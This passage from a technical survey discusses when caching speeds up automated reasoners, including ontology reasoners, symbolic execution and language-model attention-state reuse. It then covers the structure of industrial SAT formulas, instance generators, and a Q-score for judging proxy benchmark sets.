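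Caching hurt DLP on one hand-made series, the provable formulas of the class "md" in S4, a logic in which two arrows in a row always count as one. DLP got as far as the third problem with caching and the seventh without. The cache probably interfered with backjumping. A cached "unsatisfiable" answer does not record which concepts in the label caused the contradiction, so the solver has to treat all of them as causes and may return to a choice that had nothing to do with the failure.

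Two other results in the companion paper fit this explanation. A version of DLP without caching, backjumping or heuristics also reached only the third problem, so removing the cache seems to help only if backjumping remains. FaCT, a related solver with less complete caching, reached the eighth. But FaCT differs from DLP in other ways, so its result supports the explanation only weakly.

### Recurrence and cost

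A cache saves time only if subproblems recur and if solving them again would take longer than looking up the answer. Suppose that a subproblem takes time *s* to solve and a lookup takes time *k*, and that the cache already holds the answer for a share *h* of subproblems (the hit rate). Without a cache, each subproblem takes *s*. With one, the solver spends *k* on every lookup and *s* on the share 1 − *h* that it still has to solve, so

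speed-up = *s* / (*k* + (1 − *h*)*s*).

In an invented case, subproblems take 10 milliseconds, lookups take 0.1 milliseconds and the hit rate is 95%. Caching cuts the average time per subproblem to 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.6 milliseconds, a speed-up of about 17. In another invented case with the same lookup time, subproblems take 0.05 milliseconds and never recur. Caching then raises the average to 0.15 milliseconds, making this part of the work three times slower.

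These cases differ in both cost and recurrence. Changing one at a time shows that a cache needs both:

| | No subproblem recurs (*h* = 0) | 95% recur (*h* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Costly subproblems (*s* = 10 ms) | 0.99 | 16.7 |
| Cheap subproblems (*s* = 0.05 ms) | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Rearranging the formula shows that a cache saves time only when the hit rate *h* is greater than *k*/*s*. For subproblems that are quick to solve, *k*/*s* is 2, so no hit rate is high enough, and the cache halves the speed even when they recur constantly. For subproblems that are slow to solve, the cache wastes about 1% of the time if they never recur.

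The PS12 formulas fail because each world takes almost no time to check. Each box contains a clause with three of the four variables. If □(A or B or C) is false, some world must make A, B and C all false, which leaves only D open. Any other clause that has to hold in that world also uses three of the four variables, so at least two of its variables are already settled. The clause is then either already decided or fixes the value of D, so the solver never has to choose between alternatives.

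PS12 therefore could not have shown a benefit from caching, however often its labels recurred. Horrocks and Patel-Schneider also attributed the result to the formulas' lack of hard modal subproblems. By limiting the depth to 1, Hustadt and Schmidt had removed the nested subproblems for which ontology solvers need a cache.

Caching did not make PS12 noticeably slower, although the formula might suggest that it should have, because the solver spends most of its time on PS12 choosing which boxes are true. If checking worlds takes 2% of the total time and caching makes that part take three times as long, the total rises by only 4%.

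On GALEN, caching cut the loading time by 94.5%, so at least that share of the work done without a cache must have been avoidable. The hit rate need not have been 94.5%, because the formula assumes that all subproblems take equally long to solve. A cache that answers only one subproblem in ten can still give a speed-up approaching twenty if those subproblems account for 95% of the solving time. Interpreting a hit rate therefore requires knowing how long the recurring subproblems take to solve.

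Separate evidence that GALEN is repetitive comes from FaCT, which used a different kind of cache. Classification involves testing whether one concept subsumes another, and the answer is usually no. FaCT stored the top of the example it had built for each concept and for its negation. To test whether every pneumonia is a fracture, it could compare the stored examples of a pneumonia and of something that is not a fracture. If nothing in them conflicted, joining the two gave a pneumonia that was not a fracture, and FaCT did not need a new test.

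This reduced the number of satisfiability tests for GALEN by 81%, from 122,695 to 23,492. Horrocks added that the percentage of time saved was even greater, because without the cache the solver repeated some of its slowest tests many times with minor variations. GALEN thus appears to meet both conditions. But FaCT's cache reused answers for whole concepts, while DLP's needs identical labels, so these figures do not measure how often DLP found a stored label.

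### One solver and one ontology

The explanation based on how often subproblems recur and how long they take to solve has less direct support than the timings, because Horrocks and Patel-Schneider did not report hit rates, solving times for subproblems or lookup times for any of the three sets. The structure of PS12 is strong evidence that its subproblems are quick to solve, but for GALEN, both the recurrence and the long solving times are inferences from the speed-up and from FaCT. Counting the hits and timing the misses in the same runs would have tested the explanation directly.

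The figure of eighteen may also depend on a few concepts, because loading time is a sum over tens of thousands of tests and a handful of very slow ones can dominate it. GALEN has such tests. With backjumping switched off, Horrocks encountered individual tests that neither FaCT nor DLP could finish in several weeks. If caching mainly helped with a few tests of this kind, a somewhat different medical ontology without them might show a much smaller benefit.

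Horrocks and Patel-Schneider simplified GALEN for the comparison with KRIS in the companion paper. They made all its roles non-transitive and removed its inclusion axioms, which state general rules rather than define a particular concept. Transitive roles are one of the features that require blocking, and blocking restricts which answers a solver can store, so caching might help less on the full ontology. But the full ontology also has more axioms to expand at each node, so each cache hit would save more work. Results from the simplified version cannot show which effect is larger.

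Switching off one component at a time also does not show how the components interact. The 4,808 seconds measure what caching adds to a solver that already has backjumping and semantic branching. The version of DLP without caching, backjumping or heuristics had not finished GALEN after four hours, and neither had KRIS, so a solver with a different design might gain more or less from the same cache.

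Horrocks and Patel-Schneider would have preferred to test on actual ontologies, but very few used the more powerful features of FaCT and DLP. They thought neither artificial set was very good for their purposes. They expected the difficulty of realistic ontologies to come from the number of successors and their interaction with the rest of the problem. The hand-made formulas were closer to this, but too few of them were hard. *Evaluating Optimized Decision Procedures for Propositional Modal K(m) Satisfiability* (2002) later varied the depth of nesting and the proportion of plain variables, which PS12 had held fixed. It again used random formulas, to test DLP and a version of KSAT, so GALEN remained the only ontology behind the eighteenfold figure.

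## Later tests of caching: ontologies, program analysis and language-model serving

Caching did not help DLP on random formulas with boxes nested one level deep, but it can help a great deal on artificial problems that go one level deeper. Haarslev and Möller, in *Consistency Testing* (2000), ran their solver RACE on problems from a competition for modal provers. The PSAT group included problems of depth 1 and depth 2, and RACE took about ten times as long on the depth-2 problems without its cache as with it. They gave no such figure for depth 1. Depth may not be the whole explanation, because each PSAT problem also has axioms that every world must satisfy, so each world takes more work to check than in PS12.

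RACE could also try to join stored examples, much as FaCT did when it loaded GALEN. Haarslev and Möller turned this off for the competition problems because the attempts took more time than they saved. Joining stored examples had therefore helped on the ontology but slowed reasoning on the artificial problems, while another form of reuse helped on both.

### Ontology reasoners

Ding and Haarslev tested a prototype of their cache for ontologies with inverse roles on synthetic satisfiability problems and measured a two- to tenfold gain. The cache does not reuse a result if the axioms leave any doubt about whether conditions might pass back to a parent node, so an ontology full of inverse roles might benefit much less. The prototype also had only a weak form of backjumping, and a cache helps less in a solver that already avoids more repeated work. They were still preparing a more realistic benchmark.

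*An Experimental Evaluation of Global Caching for ALC (System Description)* (Goré and Postniece, 2008) compared several caching policies inside one program with one search strategy. The program could store nothing, store only "unsatisfiable" answers, use a mixed policy, or use global caching, which shares results across the whole search. Global caching did better than the others in most cases but not all. Because only the caching policy changed, the exceptions must come from the formulas, not from differences between solvers.

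Many ontologies also contain facts about individuals, for example that a particular patient is in Ward 7. If the definition of a concept mentions Ward 7, even a question about general concepts may depend on those facts, and a simple reasoner works through all of them again for every test. Steigmiller, Glimm and Liebig reduced this repetition in their reasoner Konclude (*Completion Graph Caching for Expressive Description Logics*, 2015). Konclude first builds one example containing all the individuals, to check that the ontology is consistent. Each later test adds an assumption to that example, and Konclude reworks only the individuals that the assumption might affect.

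Many reasoners already reused facts in the stored example that follow from the axioms whatever choices the reasoner makes. Konclude can also reuse facts that depend on which alternative it picked in an "or", because it checks whether the new assumption could disturb that choice. Steigmiller and colleagues timed classification and realisation (finding the concepts that each individual falls under), with a limit of 300 seconds per run.

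| Ontology and task | No reuse | Only facts that involve no choice | Konclude's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, classification | 49.5 s | 29.6 s | 0.8 s |
| UOBM-1, classification | 240.6 s | 4.8 s | 1.1 s |
| DPC1, classification | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| DPC1, realisation | Over 300 s | 53.3 s | 20.5 s |

On DPC1, the cache made realisation at least fourteen times faster, but a developer who timed only classification would conclude that it was useless. To create a realistic test instance, the tester therefore has to choose a real ontology and also know which reasoning tasks users will run on it.

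Steigmiller and colleagues also ran 200 ontologies from a reasoner competition. Caching had no significant effect on many of them, but it cut the total classification time from 3,996 seconds to 1,606. The total fell to 725 seconds when Konclude also cached the satisfiability of labels, a technique many reasoners switch off for ontologies whose definitions mention individuals. Together, the two made classification 5.5 times faster, but these totals leave out 1,331 seconds of preparation and consistency checking. With that time included, the speedup is 2.6 times, which is closer to what someone loading the ontologies would notice.

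Users also edit their ontologies, and an edit can invalidate stored results. Steigmiller and colleagues simulated edits by removing and adding random facts. When the changes amounted to 1% of DPC1's facts, reusing stored results cut realisation from 29.1 to 14.0 seconds. At 4%, it cut the time only from 29.3 to 26.7 seconds, and on UOBM-1 updating the classification took longer than the original classification. Real edits probably cluster in one part of an ontology and invalidate fewer stored results than random ones, so this test may understate the benefit.

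### The same data with different queries

In concept learning, a program searches for a description that fits some individuals and excludes others, such as one that separates compounds that cause cancer from those that do not. It tries a series of candidate descriptions, using a reasoner to list the individuals that fit each one. Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2026), in *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning*, stored these lists. Their cache can combine the lists for "patient" and "smoker" to answer a query about patients who smoke, even if that query is new.

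They first sampled between 1,236 and 2,105 descriptions for each of four datasets and had five reasoners find the individuals matching each description. On two of the larger datasets, a large cache cut the four conventional reasoners' time by 25% to 60%. But sampled queries may repeat less often than a working program's, so the tests with actual learning programs are more informative.

Caching cut the average time of OCEL, which refines its candidates step by step, from over 100 seconds to under 20 on a carcinogen dataset. It did not speed up EvoLearner, which creates a large population of candidates at the start and mostly evaluates each one once, so few queries recur. Both programs used the same datasets and cache, so the repetition came from how the program searched and not from the data.

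An ordinary cache, which reuses an answer only for an identical description, gave little or no benefit and sometimes slowed the learners down. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues took this as evidence that a cache must use the meaning of the descriptions. That is probably right, but their own cache also answers queries differently, by splitting the description and combining lists instead of passing the whole description to the reasoner. They did not test a version that splits descriptions but stores nothing, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from storage.

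The two methods may compute different things. The new cache counts every individual missing from its list of smokers as a non-smoker, whereas standard description logic requires the axioms to prove that an individual is a non-smoker.

### Program analysis

Symbolic execution explores what a program can do by running it on symbols instead of actual inputs. Suppose a program calculates a fare from a passenger's age and the distance travelled. When it checks whether the passenger is under 18, the analysis follows both outcomes and records "age < 18" for one path and "age ≥ 18" for the other. When the program checks whether the distance is over 100 km, each path splits again. A solver determines whether any input could meet all the conditions on a path, and the analysis drops the paths that no input could take.

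Each query repeats an earlier one with a condition added, so the queries are closely related but rarely identical. With ten checks on ten unrelated inputs, the solver receives 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 queries, all different, so a cache that stores whole queries never finds a match. If the analysis splits each query into parts that share no variables, there are only 20 different parts, two for each check, and the solver needs to solve each one only once. But if the program compares the first input with the second, the second with the third and so on, the conditions in each query are all connected and the queries can't be split.

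*Green* (Visser, Geldenhuys and Dwyer, 2012) presents a general framework for reusing constraints in program analysis. As *Optimised constraint solving for real-world problems* (2019) describes it, Green splits a query into independent parts and then puts each part into a standard form. With standard variable names and a standard order, "x > 5 and x + y < 9" and "b + a < 9 and a > 5" become the same cache entry, so the cache can match repeated constraints even when the original queries wrote them differently.

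Jia, Ghezzi and Ying (2015), in *Enhancing Reuse of Constraint Solutions to Improve Symbolic Execution*, extended reuse to queries that are not equivalent, using the looser subset and superset matching that Horrocks had been unsure about for ontology reasoners. This matching slows lookups, but it is more likely to save time overall in symbolic execution than in ontology reasoning, because queries grow by one condition at a time and many contain earlier ones.

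The benefit still varies from program to program. *Pending Constraints in Symbolic Execution* (2020) reports that KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, answers many queries without calling its solver, but *Partial Solution Based Constraint Solving Cache in Symbolic Execution* acknowledges that caching does not perform well on all programs. The examples with ten inputs suggest an explanation, since splitting would do well on a benchmark of programs whose inputs hardly interact but not on one full of connected comparisons.

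Yang, Păsăreanu and Khurshid pointed out in *Memoized Symbolic Execution* that a developer may run the analysis to find a bug, fix the bug and then run the analysis again on almost the same program. A cache that is kept between runs can help with the second run. A benchmark that analyses each program only once cannot measure that benefit, even if all its programs are real.

### Language-model serving

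A language model processes a request as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes attention states, which are numbers it uses to process later tokens. A token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the states for those tokens are identical, so a server can save them from the first request and reuse them for the second. Current systems reuse only matching beginnings, so if the first word differs, the server has to compute everything again, even if the rest of the text is the same.

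Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, studied requests to Alibaba's cloud service from one week in December 2024 and one week in February 2025. One set came from people using chatbots and similar services, and the other from businesses whose programs called the model directly. With unlimited storage, the server could have reused 62% of the states for the consumer requests and 54% for the business requests. Earlier papers with synthetic workloads had reported more than 80%.

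That difference in rates produces a larger difference in the possible speedup. At 80%, a server still has to compute a fifth of the states, so it can read requests at most five times as fast as without a cache. At 62% the limit is 2.6 times, and at 54% it is 2.2. These limits leave out the time the model takes to write its answer, which this kind of reuse does not shorten. The comparison is loose, because the earlier papers used other requests and other systems, and nobody ran both kinds of workload through the same server. It shows that the synthetic rates did not carry over to this provider, but it does not show which feature of the synthetic requests was responsible.

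One likely difference is the source of the repetition. In the business requests, 97% of the reuse came from requests with no earlier turn. Programs send the same instructions repeatedly, followed by a different document each time. Designers had assumed that most reuse comes from conversations, in which each new message arrives with the whole exchange so far. A test built only from conversations would miss the reuse across separate requests, and a server tuned on it might discard the shared instructions too early.

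Timing also matters because a real cache has limited space and must delete entries. In the consumer requests, 80% of reuse happened within ten minutes, and in the business requests within ten seconds. ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations, does not record when each message was sent, so a tester who uses it has to invent the arrival times, which determine how long the cache must keep each entry.

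Wang and colleagues used what they had learned to design a new rule for deleting cache entries. The rule estimates how likely each entry is to be needed again from the type of request and the number of turns so far. It helped more with the consumer requests than with the business ones. Almost all business requests have a single turn, and the records do not divide them into types, so the rule has little information to use and in effect deletes whatever has gone unused longest, as ordinary caches do.

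To test the rule, they had to rebuild the requests without the text, because Alibaba's privacy policy allowed them only scrambled codes for the tokens. They filled each block of text with random tokens, using the same tokens for matching blocks. The requests are nonsense, but they repeat one another just as the originals did and keep the original answer lengths. For measuring a cache, these synthetic instances are more realistic than genuine conversations with invented arrival times, though they would be useless for judging the quality of the model's answers.

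These reuse rates may not last. Wang and colleagues noted that new uses, such as models that reason at length, were already emerging, and left them for later work. A program that resends a long and growing history at every step would probably increase reuse, while one that puts the current time at the start of each request could nearly eliminate it.

### The strength of the baseline

Even on realistic instances, the benefit of a cache depends on what the system would do without it. On UOBM-1, Konclude's full method was about 220 times as fast as no reuse, but only about four times as fast as reusing just the facts that involve no choice. Many reasoners already reused those facts, so four is the better estimate of what their users would gain. The choice of baseline matters much less on Wine, where the corresponding gains are 62 and 37 times.

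The same applies to the rule for deleting attention states. Its hit rate was 8.1% to 23.9% higher than those of the other rules Wang and colleagues tried, but only 1.5% to 3.9% higher than the best of them. Even so, they reported that users' wait for the first token, including time in the queue, fell by 28.3% to 41.9%. Small savings can have large effects on a busy server because each request that finishes sooner also shortens the wait for those behind it.

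In program analysis, the solvers that caching is compared against have become faster, and some have an incremental mode, which keeps the work done on earlier conditions when the analysis adds a new one. In *Constraint Caching Revisited* (2020), Taljaard, Geldenhuys and Visser asked whether caching still saves time with such a solver. The speed-up formula shows how much the answer depends on the solver's speed. Suppose that preparing and looking up a query takes 1 millisecond and that the cache answers 80% of queries. If the solver needs 20 milliseconds per query, caching makes the analysis four times as fast. If an incremental solver needs 2 milliseconds, caching makes it 1.4 times as fast, and at 1 millisecond caching slows it down. The figures for incremental solvers overstate the benefit of caching, because a solver that has skipped several queries must first process the conditions it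 missed.

*Cache-a-lot* (Sadykov, Abdullin and Akhin, 2025) describes frequent solver calls as the main bottleneck in symbolic execution, so caching could still help. But a slow solver can be improved in many ways, and the bottleneck alone does not show that caching is the best of them.

The eighteenfold speedup on GALEN depends on its baseline in the same way. Caching saved DLP 4,544 of 4,808 seconds. If a newer solver did that repeated work in a tenth of the time and nothing else changed, loading GALEN without a cache would take about 718 seconds. The cache would still reduce this to 264 seconds, but the speedup on the same realistic ontology would be less than threefold.

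## The structure of industrial satisfiability problems and attempts to imitate it

Solvers for propositional satisfiability can solve industrial formulas with millions of variables, yet they can fail on random formulas with a few hundred. Industrial formulas encode practical problems, such as checking a circuit design or planning a timetable. Researchers have measured several differences between these formulas and random ones, and have built generators that reproduce the distinctive features of industrial formulas, hoping to give testers an unlimited supply of realistic ones.

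### Conflict-driven clause learning

The solvers that do best on industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it finds the variable settings that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Suppose a formula has four clauses: "not A or B", "C or D", "not B or not E or F", and "not E or not F".

1. The solver chooses to make A true. The first clause then forces B to be true.
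2. It chooses to make C true, which satisfies the second clause.
3. It chooses to make E true. The third clause now forces F to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, which is a conflict.
4. It combines the two clauses in conflict. If F is true, E must be false. If F is false, B or E must be false. In both cases "not B or not E" holds, so the solver adds this as a new clause.
5. It goes back to the point where B had just become true. This undoes the choice of C, which had nothing to do with the conflict. The new clause forces E to be false, and making C true again satisfies the whole formula.

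The learned clause does not mention A, so it remains useful if the solver later sets A to false. DLP's cached "unsatisfiable" answers were less precise.

Baud-Berthier, Giráldez-Cru and Simon, in *On the community structure of Bounded Model Checking SAT problems*, outline the other main parts of these solvers. The solvers prefer variables that took part in recent conflicts, restart from time to time, and delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to help.

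Solvers designed for random formulas often look ahead instead. Before each choice, they try out many variables and pick the one that simplifies the formula most. This is worthwhile for a formula with 400 variables and no obvious weak point, but very slow for one with a million. Giráldez Crú (2016), in *Beyond the Structure of SAT Formulas*, notes that no technique dominates on both kinds of formula, so developers usually specialise in one.

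### Communities of variables

Researchers compare the two kinds of formula by turning each formula into a graph. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) uses one point per variable and links two variables whenever they appear in the same clause. Each clause adds a total weight of one, so that a few long clauses don't dominate the graph. For example, a clause with three variables adds a third to each of three links.

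A community is a group of variables with many links inside the group and few to the rest. Modularity, written Q, measures how well a particular division into communities fits the graph:

Q = sum over all communities of [(share of link weight inside the community) − (share of total degree in the community)²].

The degree of a variable is the total weight of its links. The squared term is the share of weight that would fall inside the community if the variables kept their degrees but were linked at random. The modularity of a formula is the highest Q of any division.

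Suppose a formula has six variables and seven clauses of two variables each. Three clauses link A, B and C to one another, three link D, E and F, and the last links C and D. If the communities are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, each contains 3/7 of the link weight and half of the total degree, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six variables into one community gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Two equal communities with no link between them give only 0.5, so values close to 1 require many communities.

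Ansótegui and colleagues measured 18 families of industrial formulas from a 2013 solver competition. Average modularity was above 0.7 in 13 of them, although such values are rare in other kinds of network. A family of cryptographic formulas had the lowest average, 0.24. Random 3-SAT formulas with 10,000 variables, near the clause-to-variable ratio at which half are satisfiable, had a modularity of 0.17. Random formulas score above zero because they contain chance clusters, which the best division reflects. Finding the maximum modularity takes too long on large graphs, so all these figures are lower bounds.

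Some of the communities come from the way engineers write the problem as a formula. In bounded model checking, they ask whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within a given number of steps. The formula contains a copy of the circuit's variables for each step, and clauses connect each copy to the next. Baud-Berthier and colleagues analysed 400 hardware problems with 60 steps each. The average modularity was 0.76 when they treated each step as a community, but 0.92 for the communities an algorithm found. The strongest communities therefore tend to span several neighbouring steps.

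### Popular variables and long distances

Industrial formulas also use some variables far more than others. Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy (2009), in *Towards Industrial-Like Random SAT Instances*, counted occurrences in 100 industrial formulas from a 2008 competition. Variables appeared 13.6 times on average, but more than 60% appeared six times or fewer, and a small fraction appeared a huge number of times. In random 3-SAT, near the point where half the formulas are satisfiable, the average is about 12.8 and most variables are close to it.

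The industrial counts roughly follow a power law, in which the number of variables with *k* occurrences is proportional to *k* to the power −α. Graphs with this property are called scale-free. The value that fitted these formulas was α = 2.22, which makes variables with 100 occurrences about 166 times as rare as variables with 10. *On the Structure of Industrial SAT Instances* (2009), by the same three researchers, reports that most industrial families are scale-free and remain so while a solver works on them.

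A third difference concerns distance. In *The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas* (2013), Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues estimated how many circles of radius *r* are needed to cover the graph, where a circle contains all variables fewer than *r* links from its centre. In a self-similar graph, which looks much the same after groups of neighbouring points are merged, this number is proportional to *r* to the power −*d*, where *d* is the fractal dimension. Most industrial formulas had a dimension between 2 and 3, so doubling the radius divides the number of circles by between four and eight.

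In random formulas at the halfway point, increasing the radius by one link divides the number of circles needed to cover the formula by about ten. With a million variables, a single circle of radius 7 covers a random formula, whereas a self-similar formula of dimension 3 needs a radius of about 100. But in a few industrial families, including one from hardware verification and one from bioinformatics, the number of circles also fell this rapidly.

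### Where learned clauses fall

Ansótegui and colleagues ran MiniSat, a clause-learning solver, and added the clauses it learned to the formula's graph. For comparison, they added the same number of random clauses of the same lengths. New links shorten distances and raise the fractal dimension. After the solver had run for a while, the random clauses raised the dimension significantly more than the learned ones in most industrial families, so the learned clauses were mostly linking variables that were already close. In random formulas, the two kinds of clause had nearly the same effect. *The Self-Similarity of Industrial SAT Instances* (2020), a preprint, reports the same contrast.

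This would help explain why solvers specialise. A clause about one small part of a circuit can save work whenever the solver returns to that part, but a clause that joins distant variables applies only when the same unusual combination comes up again. However, some of the contrast comes from the graphs themselves. In a random formula every variable is within a few links of every other, so hardly any clause could be local, whatever the solver did.

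Local clauses can span more than one community. In 2016, Ansótegui and colleagues kept the original communities and recalculated Q with the clauses MiniSat had learned. After 1,000 conflicts, Q had fallen from 0.93 to 0.31 in a family of diagnosis problems, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 in one family of scheduling problems. They concluded that most learned clauses connect different communities. Such clauses can still be local, because variables on either side of a boundary can be close neighbours. In model checking, a clause might join two communities and still cover only a few steps of the circuit.

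### Correlation with solving time

None of these measurements shows that structure makes a formula easy. The graph of variables does not record which literals are negated, so deleting every "not" from a formula leaves the graph unchanged. But the formula becomes trivial, because making every variable true satisfies it.

High modularity does not guarantee that a formula is easy to solve either. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. Informally, adding thousands of small, separate groups of easy clauses to any hard formula raises its modularity towards 1, but the solver still has to solve the hard formula.

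Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, distinguish correlative measures, which separate industrial formulas from others and track solving time, from rigorous measures, which support a proof about how hard a formula can be. They know of no measure that does both well for a large share of industrial formulas. Treewidth, which roughly measures how close a graph is to a tree, is rigorous because formulas with small treewidth are provably easy for some algorithms. But many industrial formulas are easy despite having large treewidth.

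They proposed dividing communities into smaller communities until no further division raises modularity. This can find small communities that a single division of a large graph can miss. They calculated 49 features from the resulting tree, including the size of the smallest communities and the number of links between communities at each level. They then used these features in a statistical model to predict the logarithm of a solver's running time on 1,880 formulas. The model accounted for 83% of the variation overall and 74% among verification formulas, but only 48% among cryptographic ones. They left out formulas that the solver finished almost instantly or could not finish in 5,000 seconds, so the results may not apply to the easiest and hardest formulas.

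A model like this could succeed even if the features are only correlated with whatever makes formulas hard. Li, Chung and colleagues therefore also generated formulas, changing one feature at a time. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to over 5,000. Adding a fifth level to the tree raised it from 0.03 seconds to over 5,000.

These experiments come closer to testing cause, but they don't completely isolate structure. If every community splits into the same number of parts, adding a level multiplies the number of variables by that number. Larger communities also make the formula larger, so some of the increase may be due to size.

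Sufficiently strict limits on these features provably rule out large expanders, the highly interconnected subgraphs that usually appear in proofs that a formula is hard. But some formulas with good values for several of the features still require extremely long proofs. Hierarchical communities are a better predictor than modularity alone, but they do not yet explain why solvers succeed.

### Generators that copy one property

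In 1997 Selman, Kautz and McAllester listed ten challenges for research on satisfiability, and the tenth was to generate random formulas that behave like real ones. Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy pointed out that industrial formulas are scarce and rarely come in a series of increasing size or difficulty. They also noted that competitors cannot study generated formulas in advance.

Their own power-law generator changes only how random 3-SAT picks variables. It numbers them and picks variable *i* with probability roughly proportional to *i*^(−β). At β = 0, all variables are equally likely, as in ordinary random 3-SAT. As β rises, the first few variables appear more often. A value of 0.82 fitted the industrial formulas best. The tester sets β and the numbers of variables and clauses, and every clause has three literals. The generator negates variables and combines them into clauses at random, so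 frequent variables often appear together, but it adds no community structure.

Ansótegui and colleagues tested the formulas by comparing MiniSat with kcnfs, a solver designed for random formulas. They used formulas near each model's halfway point and chose the number of variables so that a third solver, satz, took around 100 seconds. The table gives median times for 200 formulas at each setting.

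| β | Variables | MiniSat | kcnfs | satz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 915 s | 24 s | 91 s |
| 0.5 | 800 | 220 s | 43 s | 88 s |
| 0.75 | 2,100 | 124 s | 426 s | 87 s |
| 1 | 5,500 | 81 s | 10,000 s (time limit) | 73 s |

Making some variables occur more often than others was enough to reverse the ranking of MiniSat and kcnfs. But MiniSat never overtook satz, although it does better than satz on several industrial formulas. The generated formulas were also small by industrial standards, and all their clauses had the same length.

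A second version drew clause lengths from a power law too. On formulas with 500,000 variables, MiniSat's median time was about 4 seconds, compared with 344 for satz and 5,121 for March, a look-ahead solver. The gap came almost entirely from satisfiable formulas, since satz and March needed only about 10 seconds for the unsatisfiable ones. Ansótegui and colleagues suspected that the generator produced too many short clauses full of frequently occurring variables, which make a contradiction easy to find. In a later test, power-law formulas were poor substitutes for industrial ones.

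Giráldez-Cru and Levy (2015), in *A Modularity-Based Random SAT Instances Generator*, copied communities instead. Their model, Community Attachment, divides the variables into *c* communities of equal size. With probability *P*, it takes all the variables of a clause from one community. Otherwise it takes each from a different community. A share *P* of the link weight then falls inside communities on average, and each community has 1/*c* of the total degree, so

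Q ≈ *P* − *c* × (1/*c*)² = *P* − 1/*c*.

For a modularity of 0.9 with 40 communities, the tester sets *P* to 0.925. All variables are equally likely to appear, and the clauses within each community are ordinary random 3-SAT.

Giráldez-Cru and Levy generated 200 formulas at each of five modularity values and compared March with Glucose, a clause-learning solver. At a modularity of 0.9, Glucose solved all 200 within the three-hour limit, but March solved only a few unsatisfiable ones, in which one or a few communities contained a small contradiction. March improved as modularity fell and outperformed Glucose at low values. They also found that, on another formula, MiniSat chose variables from the same community for long stretches.

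A possible reason this helps is that the formulas with a modularity of 0.9 were each close to being 40 small, easy random problems. Each formula had 5,000 variables, or 125 per community, and only 7.5% of its clauses crossed between communities. A solver that deals with one community at a time can often keep what it has learned there, while one that jumps between communities may face the same local contradiction in many combinations.

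In this test too, the formulas shrank as modularity fell, from 5,000 variables at 0.9 to 600 at 0.3. Without this adjustment they would have been either trivial or impossible to solve, but the change in size means that modularity may not account for the whole change in ranking. In *Locality in Random SAT Instances* (2017), Giráldez-Cru and Levy presented what they believed was the first generator to produce popular variables and communities together.

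### Generators that learn from examples

Someone who writes a generator by hand has to decide which properties matter. *A Systematic Survey on Deep Generative Models for Graph Generation* (2020) describes an alternative in which a neural network learns from the graphs of real formulas. These graphs usually have a node for each literal and clause, with an edge wherever a literal occurs in a clause. They record which variables are negated, so a program can turn a generated graph back into a formula.

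*G2SAT* (2019) introduced the first deep generative model of this kind. Its formulas resembled the originals in many graph statistics, and the paper reports similar solver performance, but it leaves larger and harder formulas to future work. In *HardSATGEN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that earlier learned generators, which split graphs into pieces and merge them again, did not reproduce the difficulty of the original formulas well. They blamed excessive splitting, which breaks up the logical relations within communities. Their own generator controls the splitting and merging more closely, and they reported that it was the only method that both preserved the overall structure and produced formulas of similar difficulty.

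*HardCore Generation* (2024) is less favourable about existing learned generators, reporting that they either produce formulas less than 5% as hard as the ones they imitate or take many hours for each formula. A formula can look realistic but be far too easy if a few of its clauses contradict one another. A solver can stop once it finds those clauses, but they barely affect the statistics of a large formula's graph. The paper presents a faster method for generating unsatisfiable formulas and reports that solver running times were distributed much as they were for the originals. Adding the generated formulas to an industrial training set also substantially reduced the error in predicting running times.

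Matching running times is a stricter test than matching graph statistics, but it does not ensure that solvers rank in the same order as on industrial formulas. Two solvers could each show the right spread of times on the generated formulas while doing well on different ones, or a new solver could exploit a flaw that the older solvers never encountered. The hand-made generators did reproduce a ranking, but only between solvers of very different designs, such as MiniSat and kcnfs. Developers more often need to know whether a small change to a clause-learning solver makes it faster, and tests on the generated formulas can still lead them to the wrong conclusion.

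## Measuring whether one test set can stand in for another

A developer who tests changes to a solver on generated formulas needs the changes that do well there to help on industrial formulas too. A resemblance between the two kinds of formula does little to guarantee this. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a contest that put generated formulas called Circuit-Fuzz in its industrial track because they resembled formulas from real circuits "at least superficially". The paper acknowledges that they could also have gone in the track for hand-made or random formulas.

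Bayless and colleagues proposed judging a proxy set by the decisions it leads to. They tune a solver on the proxy set, run it on the target set, and compare its performance with that of the best settings they know of for the target.

### The Q-score

Modern solvers have dozens of adjustable settings, such as how often to restart and when to delete learned clauses. Choosing values for them is a small-scale version of what developers do when they design a solver, and a program can do it automatically. The Q-score of a proxy set is

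Q = c(A(θ∗_T), T) / c(A(θ∗_S), T).

T is the target set, S is the proxy set, and A is a reference solver with adjustable settings. The cost of running A on a set X with a complete choice of settings θ is c(A(θ), X). The best settings for the target and the proxy are θ∗_T and θ∗_S, respectively, and Q is the ratio c(A(θ∗_T), T) / c(A(θ∗_S), T). If Q is 0.5, a solver tuned on the proxy costs twice as much to run on the target as one tuned on the target itself. If Q is 1, tuning on the proxy loses nothing.

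Nobody knows the best settings for certain, so Bayless and colleagues estimate Q in five steps:

1. Tune the solver on the proxy set with an automatic configurator, a program that searches for fast settings.
2. Run the tuned solver on target formulas and record its cost.
3. Run the solver on the same formulas with other known settings, including the default ones.
4. Take the lowest cost from steps 2 and 3 as the best known.
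5. Divide the best known cost by the cost from step 2.

The result can't exceed 1, because the settings from step 2 are among the candidates in step 4. If somebody later finds better settings for the target, the scores of all the other settings fall.

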